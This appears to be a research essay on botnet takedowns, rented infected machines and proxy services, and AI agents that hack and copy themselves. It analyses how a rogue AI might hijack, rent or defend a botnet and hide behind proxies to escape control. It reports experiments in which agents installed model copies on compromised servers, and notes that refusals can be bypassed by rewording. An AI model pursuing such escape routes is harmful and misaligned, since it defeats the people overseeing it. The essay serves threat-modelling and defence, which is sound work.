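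The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, so using it to change malware may seem odd. The Emotet and QakBot warrants addressed this by treating the malware's encryption keys and server lists as evidence and tools of the crime, which officers could seize. The warrants didn't allow the FBI to read the computer owners' files.

Officers normally have 14 days to carry out such a warrant, and must make reasonable efforts to tell the people affected, such as through a notice on the FBI's website or through internet providers. A judge can let them delay the notice, usually for up to 30 days. The FBI requested a delay for QakBot, as it later did for PlugX, to avoid alerting the operators.

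An American warrant doesn't determine what police may do to computers abroad. In Emotet's case, a foreign police force placed the file on a server in its own country. The FBI applied for American warrants anyway, in case a court decided that the two forces were running a joint operation. In QakBot's case, the FBI sought permission only for computers in the United States, although its servers also sent the removal program to computers in other countries. The American court papers don't state what law covered the computers abroad.

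### Should the police need the owner's consent?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2016), a digital rights group, argued in an unrelated case that placing government malware on somebody's computer is a seizure and running it is a search. It called the warrant in that case an unconstitutional "general warrant", meaning one that is too broad. In the botnet cases, by contrast, officers asked only for information about the malware, but they still used one warrant for thousands of people who weren't suspected of anything.

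Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* objected that the five-page QakBot warrant seemed to let the FBI enter every computer it could reach and find out afterwards which were infected. The affidavit has a good answer to this, which is that only an infected computer had the keys to communicate with QakBot's servers, so the FBI didn't need to search healthy computers to find the infected ones.

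Accidental damage is harder to rule out. The Santa Barbara researchers had feared it when they decided not to uninstall Torpig. ImmuniWeb, a security company, published a comment warning that removing Emotet might harm computers with unusual configurations. The FBI said it had tested its QakBot programs extensively and reviewed their code, but it couldn't test them on every configuration. Hostile states might also disguise attacks as clean-ups, according to the same comment. The American authorities published court papers, which let outsiders check what the police were allowed to do, but a hostile state could publish reassuring papers too.

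The main argument for acting without consent is urgency, because criminals could go on selling access to hundreds of thousands of computers while officials tried to contact the owners. Urgency justifies cutting off the operators more than it justifies deleting the malware. Police controlled Emotet's bots for three months before removing the malware, and the FBI asked owners of computers infected with Coreflood for written consent while the stop command limited the harm. Police can therefore ask before deleting anything, although many owners would never reply and their computers would stay infected.

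Police can sometimes disrupt a botnet without touching the bots that receive orders. In 2022, the FBI removed malware from the devices that relayed orders in a router botnet run by the GRU's Sandworm group, which cut the GRU off from the rest of the botnet.

### What the police had that an AI would not

A rogue AI couldn't get a court to give it a botnet's web addresses, or have the botnet's servers seized in several countries on the same day. It also couldn't count on help from hosting companies and internet providers, or draw on two years of international police work. The capture of Emotet therefore isn't evidence that an outsider could have captured it.

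But the police didn't rely only on legal powers. Merrick Garland, then US attorney general, said that the Justice Department had "hacked Qakbot's infrastructure", and the published affidavit doesn't reveal how the FBI got into the operators' own computers. Prosecutors also used a warrant to get customer information connected to QakBot's servers, according to the Congressional Research Service. If that information led the FBI to the operators' computers, an AI would have struggled to do the same, but a sufficiently skilled AI might have managed it if the decisive step was a technical break-in.

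Once the police had the servers and keys, they could use the operators' own systems for managing the bots. QakBot's encryption had kept outsiders away, but it didn't protect against someone who had the operators' keys.

The person who replaced Emotet's malware with GIFs is a better example of what an outsider can do without police powers. That intruder disrupted a quarter of the downloads but isn't known to have reached any command servers. Emotet's operators seem to have protected the servers that controlled their bots better than the hacked websites, which they could replace.

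The police also seized enough of Emotet's infrastructure to stop the operators from taking the bots back. An AI that captured only some of a botnet's servers would face operators who still controlled the rest, as XLab did when Bigpanzi fought back. Another intruder might also have access already, as the FBI did to QakBot's control system in August 2023.

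## GameOver Zeus and Sality, botnets without a central server

The police took over Emotet and QakBot by getting into the servers that controlled them. Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server, but police and security companies have still stopped several of them, including GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Sality in 2026. In both cases they cut the bots off from their operator but could not give the bots new orders, so the same method would be useless to a rogue AI that wanted to use the bots.

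### How bots pass on orders

Each bot keeps a list of other bots, called its peers, and contacts them regularly. The operator gives a new order to a few bots, and it spreads as others contact them, until most of the network has it. The operator can start from different bots each time. If police seize one infected computer, the rest of the network keeps working.

Routers and firewalls block unsolicited connections to most infected computers, so the network depends on the minority that anyone can reach. *Peer Pressure* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike's account of its action against Sality, calls these machines "super peers".

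Many peer-to-peer botnets also use ordinary servers, for example to collect stolen passwords. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2013) that seizing those servers usually achieves little, because the operator can use the peer network to direct the bots to new servers.

Defenders can exploit this design because bots must cooperate with machines they know nothing about. A central authority that verified each bot would bring back the single point of failure. An outsider who learns to imitate a bot can join the network and give other bots false lists of peers. If this works on enough bots, their lists end up containing only machines that the defenders run, and the whole botnet is in a sinkhole.

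### Why joining a botnet isn't commanding it

Command signing limits what such an outsider can do. The operator signs each command with a secret key, and every bot carries the matching public key to check the signature. The operator can let any machine pass commands along, because bots ignore commands without a valid signature. An outsider who joins the network can discard commands and leave bots waiting for orders, but can't give them orders of its own.

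A good engraver could copy a ring from its wax imprint, but working out a secret key from the public one is far harder, and impractical if the key is long enough.

Encryption alone doesn't give this protection. It hides orders from eavesdroppers, but each bot must contain what it needs to read them. Rossow and colleagues found that researchers could recover the encryption keys and methods of every botnet in their study by taking the malware apart. They couldn't recover a signing key that way, because the operator never puts it in the malware.

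Storm, an early peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in 2007, didn't sign its orders, and in 2008 researchers demonstrated that anybody could install programs on its bots. A stranger could have taken it over even though it had no central server for police to seize. Signing orders is a separate protection from going without a central server, and a botnet can have either one alone.

Signing has limits too. In some designs, an outsider could resend an old order that the operator had signed. A signature also proves only that somebody used the key, so a thief who copied it from the operator's computer could issue any order the operator could. Rossow and colleagues suggested that police might sometimes capture the equipment operators use to create orders, then order the bots to clean themselves up.

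### Conficker

Conficker was an early example of a huge botnet that defenders contained and nobody else was seen commanding. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier, infecting computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. A year later it was still on five to thirteen million computers, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

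The first version of Conficker wasn't peer-to-peer. Like Torpig, it generated its web addresses from the date, 250 a day, and researchers soon worked out the formula. But the bots rejected any program without a correct signature, and Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, presumed that only the malware's writer had the key. Someone who registered those addresses, as Turla did with Andromeda's, would have received connections from millions of computers but been unable to install anything on them.

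Defenders could still keep the operator away. At first a small firm called Support Intelligence registered 500 of the addresses a day at its own expense. Such an effort could fail for lack of money. In late 2008 another company, FireEye, had held off the operators of a spam botnet called Srizbi in the same way, but it couldn't afford to continue, and the operators regained control after about two weeks. In February 2009 Microsoft, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed what became the Conficker Working Group, and the managers of endings such as .com and .org agreed to block the addresses themselves.

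Conficker's operator responded within weeks with a new version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day under 110 endings and whose bots could also pass updates to one another. The group had less than three weeks to get help in more than 100 countries. It got most of the addresses blocked, largely through goodwill that a rogue AI could hardly have relied on.

Despite the containment, the operator moved nearly a million computers to the new version, and in April 2009 some of them received a spam program and fake antivirus software. The update that delivered these was programmed to delete itself on 3 May, which made some researchers think the operator had rented the botnet to another gang.

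Several experts told The Rendon Group that they feared another organisation or a government might hijack Conficker, although doing so would be complicated and take a lot of effort. The group's study reports no attempts. A successful hijacker might have stayed quiet, but researchers were watching Conficker unusually closely and would have had a good chance of noticing new programs on its bots.

The working group considered its greatest success to be cutting the operator off from the infected computers, and its greatest failure to be not cleaning them. In May 2010 Piscitello reported that millions of machines were still infected. The operator could not reach most of them, and they would not have accepted commands from anyone else.

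### Which designs resisted

Rossow and colleagues studied all eleven peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012. The botnets belonged to four malware families: GameOver Zeus, Sality, Kelihos and ZeroAccess.

The researchers first tested how well an outsider could count the bots. They asked every reachable bot for its list of peers, and they also got their own machines onto those lists and waited for bots to make contact. In 24 hours the first method found about 24,000 addresses in the two Sality networks, while the second found just over a million, about 40 times as many.

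The researchers then built prototypes of several ways to disrupt a botnet and tried them on live bots, without attempting to break up whole networks. They tested whether they could add their own machines to the bots' peer lists, remove the other peers, and stop the bots from using a backup route to their operator.

Kelihos and ZeroAccess were vulnerable because their bots readily replaced old peers with new ones, so an outsider could fill their peer lists with false entries. Defenders had already used this weakness against two earlier versions of Kelihos. GameOver Zeus and Sality were much harder to disrupt. Sality's bots favoured peers that had proved reliable, which made it difficult to remove real peers from their lists, and GameOver Zeus had backup routes in case the peer network failed.

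All eleven botnets signed their orders, including those that were easy to disrupt. An outsider could have isolated Kelihos's bots fairly easily but couldn't have forged a new order for them. A botnet's resistance to disruption is therefore a poor guide to whether someone could take it over.

A botnet's lifespan is also a poor guide to its strength. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets, even though Rossow and colleagues found it fairly simple to disrupt. Some botnets may survive because nobody has tried to stop them.

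### The weekend against GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011 as a peer-to-peer version of the banking malware Zeus. Its operators used stolen passwords to send victims' money abroad, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million. The botnet also installed Cryptolocker, an early form of ransomware that had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014.

Estimates of GameOver Zeus's size differ widely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* gives a range of 500,000 to one million computers, a quarter of them in the United States. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) claims that the operation isolated more than two million and calls this a lower bound. Rossow and colleagues had identified only about 140,000 bots in a day in November 2012. Counting for longer gives a higher total,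 as with Torpig, but that may not explain the whole difference. So many researchers had put imitation bots into the network that even CrowdStrike found it hard to tell which bots were real.

The operators had more than one way to reach their bots. If the peer network failed, the bots could try 1,000 backup web addresses a week, and the operators could try to repair the damage from their own servers. Cutting only one of these routes would have warned the operators and given them time to use the others. The defenders spent months analysing the malware, listing the backup addresses in advance and preparing the legal case.

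A federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the FBI to redirect the bots to substitute servers and record their internet addresses, so that the owners of the infected computers could get help. The Justice Department said that officers never read the contents of victims' computers. A senior department official said in a speech that the operators' infrastructure was spread across half a dozen countries. Police from eleven other countries and Europol's cybercrime centre took part in the operation. Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike did much of the technical work, and more than a dozen other organisations helped.

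The operation began on Friday 30 May 2014, when the defenders simultaneously spread a false list of peers through the network, took control of the backup addresses and disrupted the operators' own servers. Officials worked around the clock from command posts in the United States and The Hague while the operators tried to regain control of the botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that by Monday the defenders had freed more than 300,000 computers from the operators' control.

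The defenders still couldn't command the bots, because the bots accepted only programs the operators had signed. Owners had to remove the malware themselves or with help from companies and internet providers. The Shadowserver Foundation (2014) collected data on infected machines so that their owners could be warned. The technology news site CRN reported Justice Department figures of 200,407 infected systems in early June and 137,863 on 7 July. More than two-thirds of the computers were still infected after a month, although the operators could no longer use them.

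American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with being one of the botnet's administrators. By 10 July criminals were emailing new malware. Keizer reported that, according to SecureWorks, the original botnet's operators had lost access to their command servers and built a more centralised replacement. Like Emotet's operators, they were still free to start again, but this time they had to find new victims.

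### Sality after 23 years

Sality started in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them. Its peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008. Infected files kept producing new infections without any effort from the operator. The bots' main purpose was to install other programs the operator chose, including tools for sending spam and stealing passwords.

For the last eight years Sality mainly distributed EggJagger, which replaces any cryptocurrency address a victim copies with one belonging to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000. The operator also occasionally used the botnet for DDoS attacks. The day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, one attack targeted a forum where people were discussing the fighting around Kharkiv.

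On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners isolated more than 15,000 machines infected with Sality. They replaced the entries in the bots' lists of peers with their own sinkholes, starting with the machines that formed the network's backbone. CrowdStrike wrote that, from the operator's side, "infected machines simply disappear". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American authorities seized web addresses linked to Sality, while police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others. The bots might otherwise have downloaded new programs from those addresses during the operation.

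The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike told Reuters the Sality takeover was the most complex the company had carried out. Werner co-wrote the 2013 comparison that found Sality so hard to disrupt, and the botnet had barely changed since then. An updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, so the operator couldn't easily fix the botnet's weaknesses.

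CrowdStrike gained only partial control of the botnet. The defenders controlled which machines the bots connected to, but the bots would install only programs signed with the operator's keys. So even with a court's permission, they couldn't simply have sent out a removal program as the FBI did with QakBot. The malware already on the machines remained active, and CrowdStrike urged organisations to find and remove it. A program installed before the operation could presumably still steal some owners' cryptocurrency.

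Authorities announced no arrests and have not publicly identified the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. The Record notes that the operator might try to rebuild. But Sality's long life probably makes it look stronger than it was. It stole far less than GameOver Zeus, so police had less reason to spend months on it.

### An AI as intruder or operator

A rogue AI that tried to capture Sality would have faced the same obstacle as CrowdStrike did. With enough skill it might have cut off the operator, but thousands of infected computers would still have ignored its orders. Getting better at analysing malware wouldn't solve this, because the malware doesn't contain the secret key needed to sign programs. The AI would have to steal the key from the operator or persuade the operator to sign its programs.

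Either could be difficult if the operator is as elusive as Sality's. But someone who uses good cryptography can still be careless with their own computer. The FBI got into computers that QakBot's operators used, and an AI that did the same to the operator of a peer-to-peer botnet could get everything the operator had.

In 2012, the peer-to-peer botnets that were hardest for police to disrupt were also ones that outsiders could not command. Botnets such as PlugX, whose bots took commands from whoever held one server address, would be easier for a rogue AI to take over, but defenders can take them over just as easily. As police and companies keep removing the weakest botnets, an AI would be unable to command a growing share of those that remain.

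An AI that built a network like Sality, or stole its operator's key, would have the same protection. It might also defend the network better than people do. The operators of GameOver Zeus had one weekend to react to police in a dozen countries, while an AI could watch its bots constantly and respond within minutes. It could also prepare more backup channels. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four ways to send its bots instructions, some of them through public systems that defenders can't simply take offline.

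Even so, CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* reports that the company managed to disrupt the botnet. Rossow and colleagues found that every real peer-to-peer botnet they examined was vulnerable to at least one kind of disruption. An AI would be hard to dislodge from such a network, but perhaps only until defenders had studied the design and coordinated an attack.

The AI would also have to keep the signing key somewhere. If several copies of the AI could sign orders, a thief who broke into any one of them could command the whole botnet. If only one copy had the key, seizing that copy's computer could leave nobody able to command the bots.

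Isolating the bots would stop new orders but not programs already running. If the AI had installed software that could work without further instructions, defenders would have to clean the computers one by one. Millions of computers were still infected with Conficker a year and a half after the worm appeared.

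## Renting infected machines: 911 S5 and NetNut

A rogue AI would have little reason to hijack a botnet if it could buy the access it needed. Paying the people who run a botnet is usually simpler than outwitting them, and criminals have traded access to infected machines for so long that some now specialize in it.

### What an infected computer cost

In the pay-per-install trade, a customer pays a seller to install the customer's program on an agreed number of infected computers. Many sellers pay other criminals, called affiliates, to infect the computers. Affiliates are paid for each machine on which they install the seller's downloader, a small program that fetches the customers' programs. Some affiliates hide the downloader in pirated software. Others already run botnets and install it on those machines for extra income.

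In *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues examined what customers distributed this way and in which countries. They infiltrated four services between August 2010 and February 2011 with programs that imitated the downloaders. The programs requested customers' malware as an infected computer would, through connections in up to 15 countries, but were designed not to report installations, so that no affiliate got paid. The researchers collected more than a million downloads, copies of only 9,153 different programs, and ran them in isolation to identify them. Of the 20 most widespread malware families at the time, 12 were using pay-per-install.

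The sellers' advertised prices varied widely by country. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the United States or Britain, $20 to $160 elsewhere in Europe, and as little as $7 or $8 in the least popular countries, mostly in Asia. At those rates a million computers would have cost between $7,000 and $180,000, if anyone could have supplied so many. Caballero and colleagues suggested that customers' needs explained some of their preferences for particular countries. Fake antivirus software needs victims who can read its warnings and pay for it, but a program that sends spam needs little more than an internet address. Customers installing Rustock, a spam program, showed no preference for any country. A rogue AI that only needed addresses could presumably buy the cheapest installations.

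These are advertised prices from more than fifteen years ago, so they may be a poor guide to what a buyer would pay today. A later study, *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, found developers paying $0.10 to $1.50 per installation ($100 to $1,500 per thousand). But it covered commercial networks that mostly distributed nuisances such as programs that insert advertisements, so it doesn't show that criminal prices had risen.

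Buyers had to share the computers. When the researchers let one downloader run freely, it brought in password stealers, spam programs and a rival service's downloader in under ten minutes. Every extra program made the owner more likely to notice and clean the machine. Some affiliates apparently bought installations from one service to resell to another at a higher price.

In pay-per-install, the seller installs the customer's program on infected machines, which gives the customer much of what a takeover would. The program can report to the customer's own server, so it may keep working after the seller disappears. Secret Blizzard may have reached Ukrainian military computers this way, by paying to use the Amadey botnet.

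### 911 S5

Other customers want only an internet address to hide behind, so they use residential proxy services. Botnet operators supply these services too. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in October that Aisuru's operators had changed their malware to make the bots easier to rent to proxy providers. *Symbiotic parasites*, by security researchers at the network company Lumen, estimates that most small proxy services, those with fewer than 40,000 addresses, run mainly on infected routers. Large services generally have millions of addresses.

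911 S5 was one of the largest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, a Chinese national named YunHe Wang and others infected millions of home Windows computers between 2014 and July 2022. Wang allegedly spread the malware through his own VPN programs, which people install to make their browsing more private, and through pay-per-install services, so he was buying access to computers as well as selling it.

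The infected computers had used more than 19 million internet addresses, and the FBI's director called 911 S5 probably the largest botnet ever. Customers had far fewer computers to choose from at any one time. Krebs on Security said the service sold access to hundreds of thousands of computers daily.

Prosecutors said Wang received about $99 million from 2018 to July 2022, or roughly $22 million a year. The government traced 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to 911 S5 addresses, with a confirmed loss of over $5.9 billion, about sixty times Wang's revenue. The revenue and loss figures may not cover quite the same years, but they suggest that criminals paid little for the addresses compared with what they could steal by using them.

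In July 2022 the service suddenly announced that it was closing because a data breach had destroyed key parts of its business. Investigators continued to pursue 911 S5, which had first drawn their interest because some customers were using stolen credit cards to place about 2,525 fraudulent orders on a shopping website for the US military. On 24 May 2024 the authorities arrested Wang, who faced up to 65 years in prison on two computer fraud charges and charges of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They also seized 23 web addresses, more than 70 servers and about $30 million in assets.

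### NetNut and the Popa botnet

NetNut sold its proxies openly. Its parent company, Alarum Technologies, is an Israeli firm listed on Nasdaq. In November 2025, the company reported quarterly revenue of $13 million, up 81%, and credited demand from leading AI developers (Alarum Technologies, 2025). These developers use proxies to copy huge amounts of text and images from websites. According to *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices* (Bleiberg, 2026), other businesses use proxies to see how their websites look in different regions.

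Qurium's *#Op NutCracker* reports that some of the home connections came from a botnet. Qurium, which hosts websites, began investigating after 1.35 million addresses bombarded an Arab journalism organisation's site with requests on 14 May 2026. It traced the traffic to NetNut and then to Popa, a botnet of Android TV boxes. One of Popa's control addresses belonged to a company founded by NetNut's head of research and development, according to Krebs on Security (2026). He replied that his company had sold the Popa software to third parties years earlier, that the software was meant to run only with the user's consent, and that neither he nor NetNut operated the botnet.

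The proxy-tracking firm Synthient found more direct evidence in the traffic leaving Popa. It concluded with high confidence that the devices were relaying requests from NetNut's customers. This is hard to explain if NetNut had nothing to do with the botnet, although NetNut could in principle have bought the capacity from somebody else. Synthient also analysed more than 20 publishers of apps containing Popa and saw none of them ask for consent. Alarum called the reports inaccurate and rejected the word "botnet". It said that the software only shared bandwidth and that NetNut placed great emphasis on consent.

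Google (2026) estimated that NetNut's network had at least two million devices. Lumen counted 1.5 to 2.5 million addresses a day, but a researcher at Nokia thought the real total could be far higher. He saw 750,000 addresses in a day while watching only 26 of at least 359 relay servers, and he estimated that each server was handling 35,000 to 60,000 devices at once. Multiplying these figures to get a total would be a mistake, because even at 35,000 each, the 26 servers would have 910,000 connections. That is more than the number of addresses he saw, so some devices were probably connected to several servers or sharing an address.

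On 2 July 2026 the FBI and IRS criminal investigators seized hundreds of web addresses, with help from Google, Lumen and the Shadowserver Foundation. Google disabled accounts that NetNut had used to control devices and set Android's built-in protection to disable apps containing NetNut's software. The FBI had been investigating for more than a year, according to Bleiberg. Poireault (2026) reported in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that NetNut's main sales website initially stayed online after the FBI's notice had appeared on another of its sites.

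Alarum promised to cooperate and to hold accountable anyone who had misused its infrastructure. Later that month, Alarum Technologies (2026) said it still didn't know the exact cause of the disruption. It had hired outside investigators, was dismissing or suspending about a third of its staff, and was considering how to restart the service.

### A thin line between a proxy service and a botnet

A proxy company can route traffic through a TV box that arrives infected or through an app whose user has agreed to share a connection. Only the app's user has consented, and that consent is often doubtful. The proxy-tracking company Spur found proxy software in more than 42% of the apps available for LG televisions and over a quarter of those for Samsung's. Many of these apps disclose it in the fine print, but a child who installs a game can agree on behalf of the whole household. In November 2026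 Krebs on Security reported that strangers could rent the internet addresses of devices belonging to several White House staff members.

NetNut also obtained IP addresses through contracts with internet providers, and the FBI seized the domain of the business that arranged them. *The FBI & Google Disrupt NetNut's Residential Proxy Network* (Dubois, 2026), an article for a site that reviews proxy services, expresses concern about the seizure because the providers had knowingly agreed. But their customers hadn't necessarily agreed, and Spur found that some of the addresses belonged to institutions whose users had never opted in.

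A rogue AI could therefore buy much of the cover a botnet offers from commercial providers. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 hacking groups using devices it suspected were NetNut's. An AI's traffic would not stand out there, since automated data collection for AI companies was a large part of the business.

### Renting compared with hijacking

Hijacking a botnet can be cheaper than renting one. Sekoia paid $7 for control of the PlugX botnet, and an intruder who guesses a password pays nothing. But such opportunities are rare, while proxies and installations on infected machines have been on sale for years. Many proxy services charge by the gigabyte, so hiding a program that checks in occasionally costs little, but sending a large AI model's weights through rented connections could cost a lot.

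Renting proxies also takes very little skill. Buying installations takes more, because the customer has to supply both a program that antivirus software won't immediately recognise and a server to control it.

Hijackers don't have to pay a seller, who may keep records of a customer's payments, messages and connection times. Police may get all of these records by seizing the service. The U.S. Justice Department described the action against NetNut as targeting its users as well as its administrators. Careless customers can also put other customers at risk, as when the fraud on the military shopping site helped to expose 911 S5. But a hijacker may alert the operator, who has good reason to investigate an intruder and a financial reason to ignore what a paying customer does.

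Customers lose out if the seller vanishes, as 911 S5 did, or loses millions of devices in a takedown, as NetNut did, but they can switch to another seller. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) reports, citing Ben Brundage of Synthient, that NetNut became much more popular after Google acted against its biggest competitor, Ipidea, in January. Some pay-per-install customers also used more than one service. Of the 20 malware families that Caballero and colleagues collected most often in August 2010, seven came from multiple services.

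Rented access may therefore last longer than stolen access. 911 S5 operated for about eight years and Popa for at least four, while the Santa Barbara researchers lost control of Torpig after ten days. The GRU kept its access to Moobot's routers for 21 months, but a hijacker can't count on other botnet operators being as tolerant as Moobot's.

### What would stop an AI from being a customer

An AI would first need money and a way to send it. This could be a serious obstacle for an AI that has just lost access to its developers' computers, but a small one if it has already stolen or earned some money. Software payments are also becoming common. Feisty Duck's *The threat of residential proxies* cites a payment standard, created by Cloudflare and Coinbase, that lets automated programs pay websites for access.

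The AI might then have to prove its identity. Alarum said NetNut checked its customers' identities, but Spur reported that an individual could sign up and use the network without any meaningful check. Resellers, who sold NetNut's proxies under their own brands, typically made no checks, and some sold access for as little as $5. Spur's account doesn't suggest that NetNut or its resellers required customers to be human.

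Proper identity checks on customers would probably do more than better-defended botnets to hinder an AI that rented infected machines to hide its activity. A stronger password on an operator's control panel keeps out thieves but doesn't affect paying customers. It might also make the botnet harder for the police to take over. Identity checks could cover much of the market at once, because many brands resell the same few networks, but only if resellers also had to identify their own customers. A check at NetNut alone would have identified the resellers but not their customers. An AI could still pass a check with the help of a human accomplice, but the police could then find the accomplice.

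Identity checks depend on sellers having something to lose if they skip them. A listed company may tighten its rules to protect its business, but 911 S5 earned its money from people who wanted to hide their identities, and criminals who sell installations have no reason to ask for identification. Caballero and colleagues thought pay-per-install services were good targets for takedowns because many kinds of malware depended on a few of them. But they expected sellers to rebuild easily, and recommended concentrating on arresting the people in charge. Wang's case supports their view, since the authorities found he had already begun to relaunch 911 S5 under a new name.

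## AI agents that break into and use other people's computers

Renting infected machines or stealing them from a criminal saves an AI the work of breaking in. An AI that could easily break into suitable computers by itself would gain much less from either. In 2026, researchers measured in a laboratory how well AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks step by step with ordinary software tools) can break into computers by themselves. Several agents also broke into real organisations' systems without anyone asking them to.

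### From separate skills to a complete break-in

Researchers first tested the necessary skills one at a time. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covered obtaining money and computers, copying a model's weights out of storage, getting a model to run on a new machine, and keeping it there. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But RepliBench did not test the whole sequence, and an AI that sometimes completes each step may still fail to complete them all in a row.

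In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), the AI safety group Palisade Research describes more than 1,000 runs of an AI agent. In each run, the agent received one written instruction to break into a particular server, find login details there, and use them to install a working AI model and the software that lets the model act as an agent. Nobody helped it after that. A run counted as a success only if the newly installed model answered requests.

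The researchers made the break-in easy. Each target ran a website they had built with one simple flaw, and anyone who exploited it could find the server's login details. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Agent | Model it installed | Runs | Gained full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
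| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target every time but left a working copy only twice. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, almost entirely because of better results after the break-in, at moving about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting the model to run. An AI that took over a botnet could skip the break-in, but it would still have to install the model, which is where Opus 4 usually failed.

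Starting with access to the targets would have helped the open-weight models more. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 28 of its 48 runs, and 16 of those 28 ended with a working copy. If it had started every run with control and then done equally well, its success rate would have been 57% instead of 33%. That is roughly consistent with a 2025 experiment in which Pan and colleagues gave an older Qwen model direct access to the target and it copied itself in 70% of attempts. The two experiments used different software, so this is only a rough check.

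### Why the 81% is not a model copying itself

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, and Claude had no access to them during the tests. It ran on its usual servers throughout and sent instructions to the researchers' machine over the internet. In successful runs, it installed and ran Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the target. The researchers had put the model's files on the starting machine, but in some runs the agent ignored them and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can get open-weight models.

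Air and colleagues present the 81% as an estimate of what open-weight models will manage once they catch up with the best commercial ones. A rogue Claude would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself, which the experiment didn't test. An open-weight model wouldn't have to do this, so the best result for true self-copying was Qwen3.6-27B's 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 installed somebody else's model at the same rate.

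Leaving out refusals makes some of these figures much higher. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it left a working copy in only about 15% of all runs. The higher figures are more useful here because a rogue AI presumably wouldn't refuse to carry out its own plan, and a criminal can often get past a refusal by describing the task differently.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could keep spreading on its own. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India, although each machine had a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

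We can't estimate from one successful chain how often chains succeed. If every step worked a third of the time, only one attempt in 27 would get through three steps without a failure. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, even though each attempt started from a copy that had worked. However, a failed copy could try again, and a spreading AI needs only some of its attempts to succeed.

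### A worm that runs on captured processors

Palisade's agents attacked one known target at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI agent into an isolated network of 33 machines and let it choose its own route. The network contained Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, each with a type of weakness common in company networks. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the agent gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network.

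The worm didn't use a commercial AI service. When it captured a machine with a graphics processor, it installed an open-weight model that could run on a single graphics processor. Copies on weaker machines carried no model and sent their queries to a captured processor elsewhere in the network. This is the best evidence so far that a botnet of weak devices could give an AI some help in spreading. Cameras and routers can't run a capable model, but they can give an AI access to networks it couldn't otherwise reach, as long as a few better machines run the model.

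An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws those attacks exploit stops the worm. This worm worked out an attack for each machine. It could read published warnings about new flaws, so it also exploited three that became public after its model's training data ended.

This reasoning made the worm slow. According to Guan and colleagues, it took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Mirai, which only tried a short list of passwords, infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The AI worm could get into machines that Mirai couldn't, but an AI that wanted a million devices quickly would still save a great deal of time by taking over an existing botnet.

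### Planted flaws and conspicuous traffic

Neither experiment shows that an AI could spread like this on the open internet. Specialists quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* criticized the Palisade study because the researchers had planted the flaws, told the models to replicate and given them the tools. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, saw the work as a series of fairly standard hacking tasks rather than a new form of machine life.

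Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had none of the defences that real servers usually have, such as software that detects intruders, and real websites rarely leave a server's login details so easy to find. They answer that AI models are getting better at hacking anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is fair, since much of the improvement in their results came from that stage. But the 81% is weak evidence of how often an AI could break into a well-defended company.

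The agents didn't have to search for victims either. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors. A captured botnet would come with a list of vulnerable machines, but most would lack such processors.

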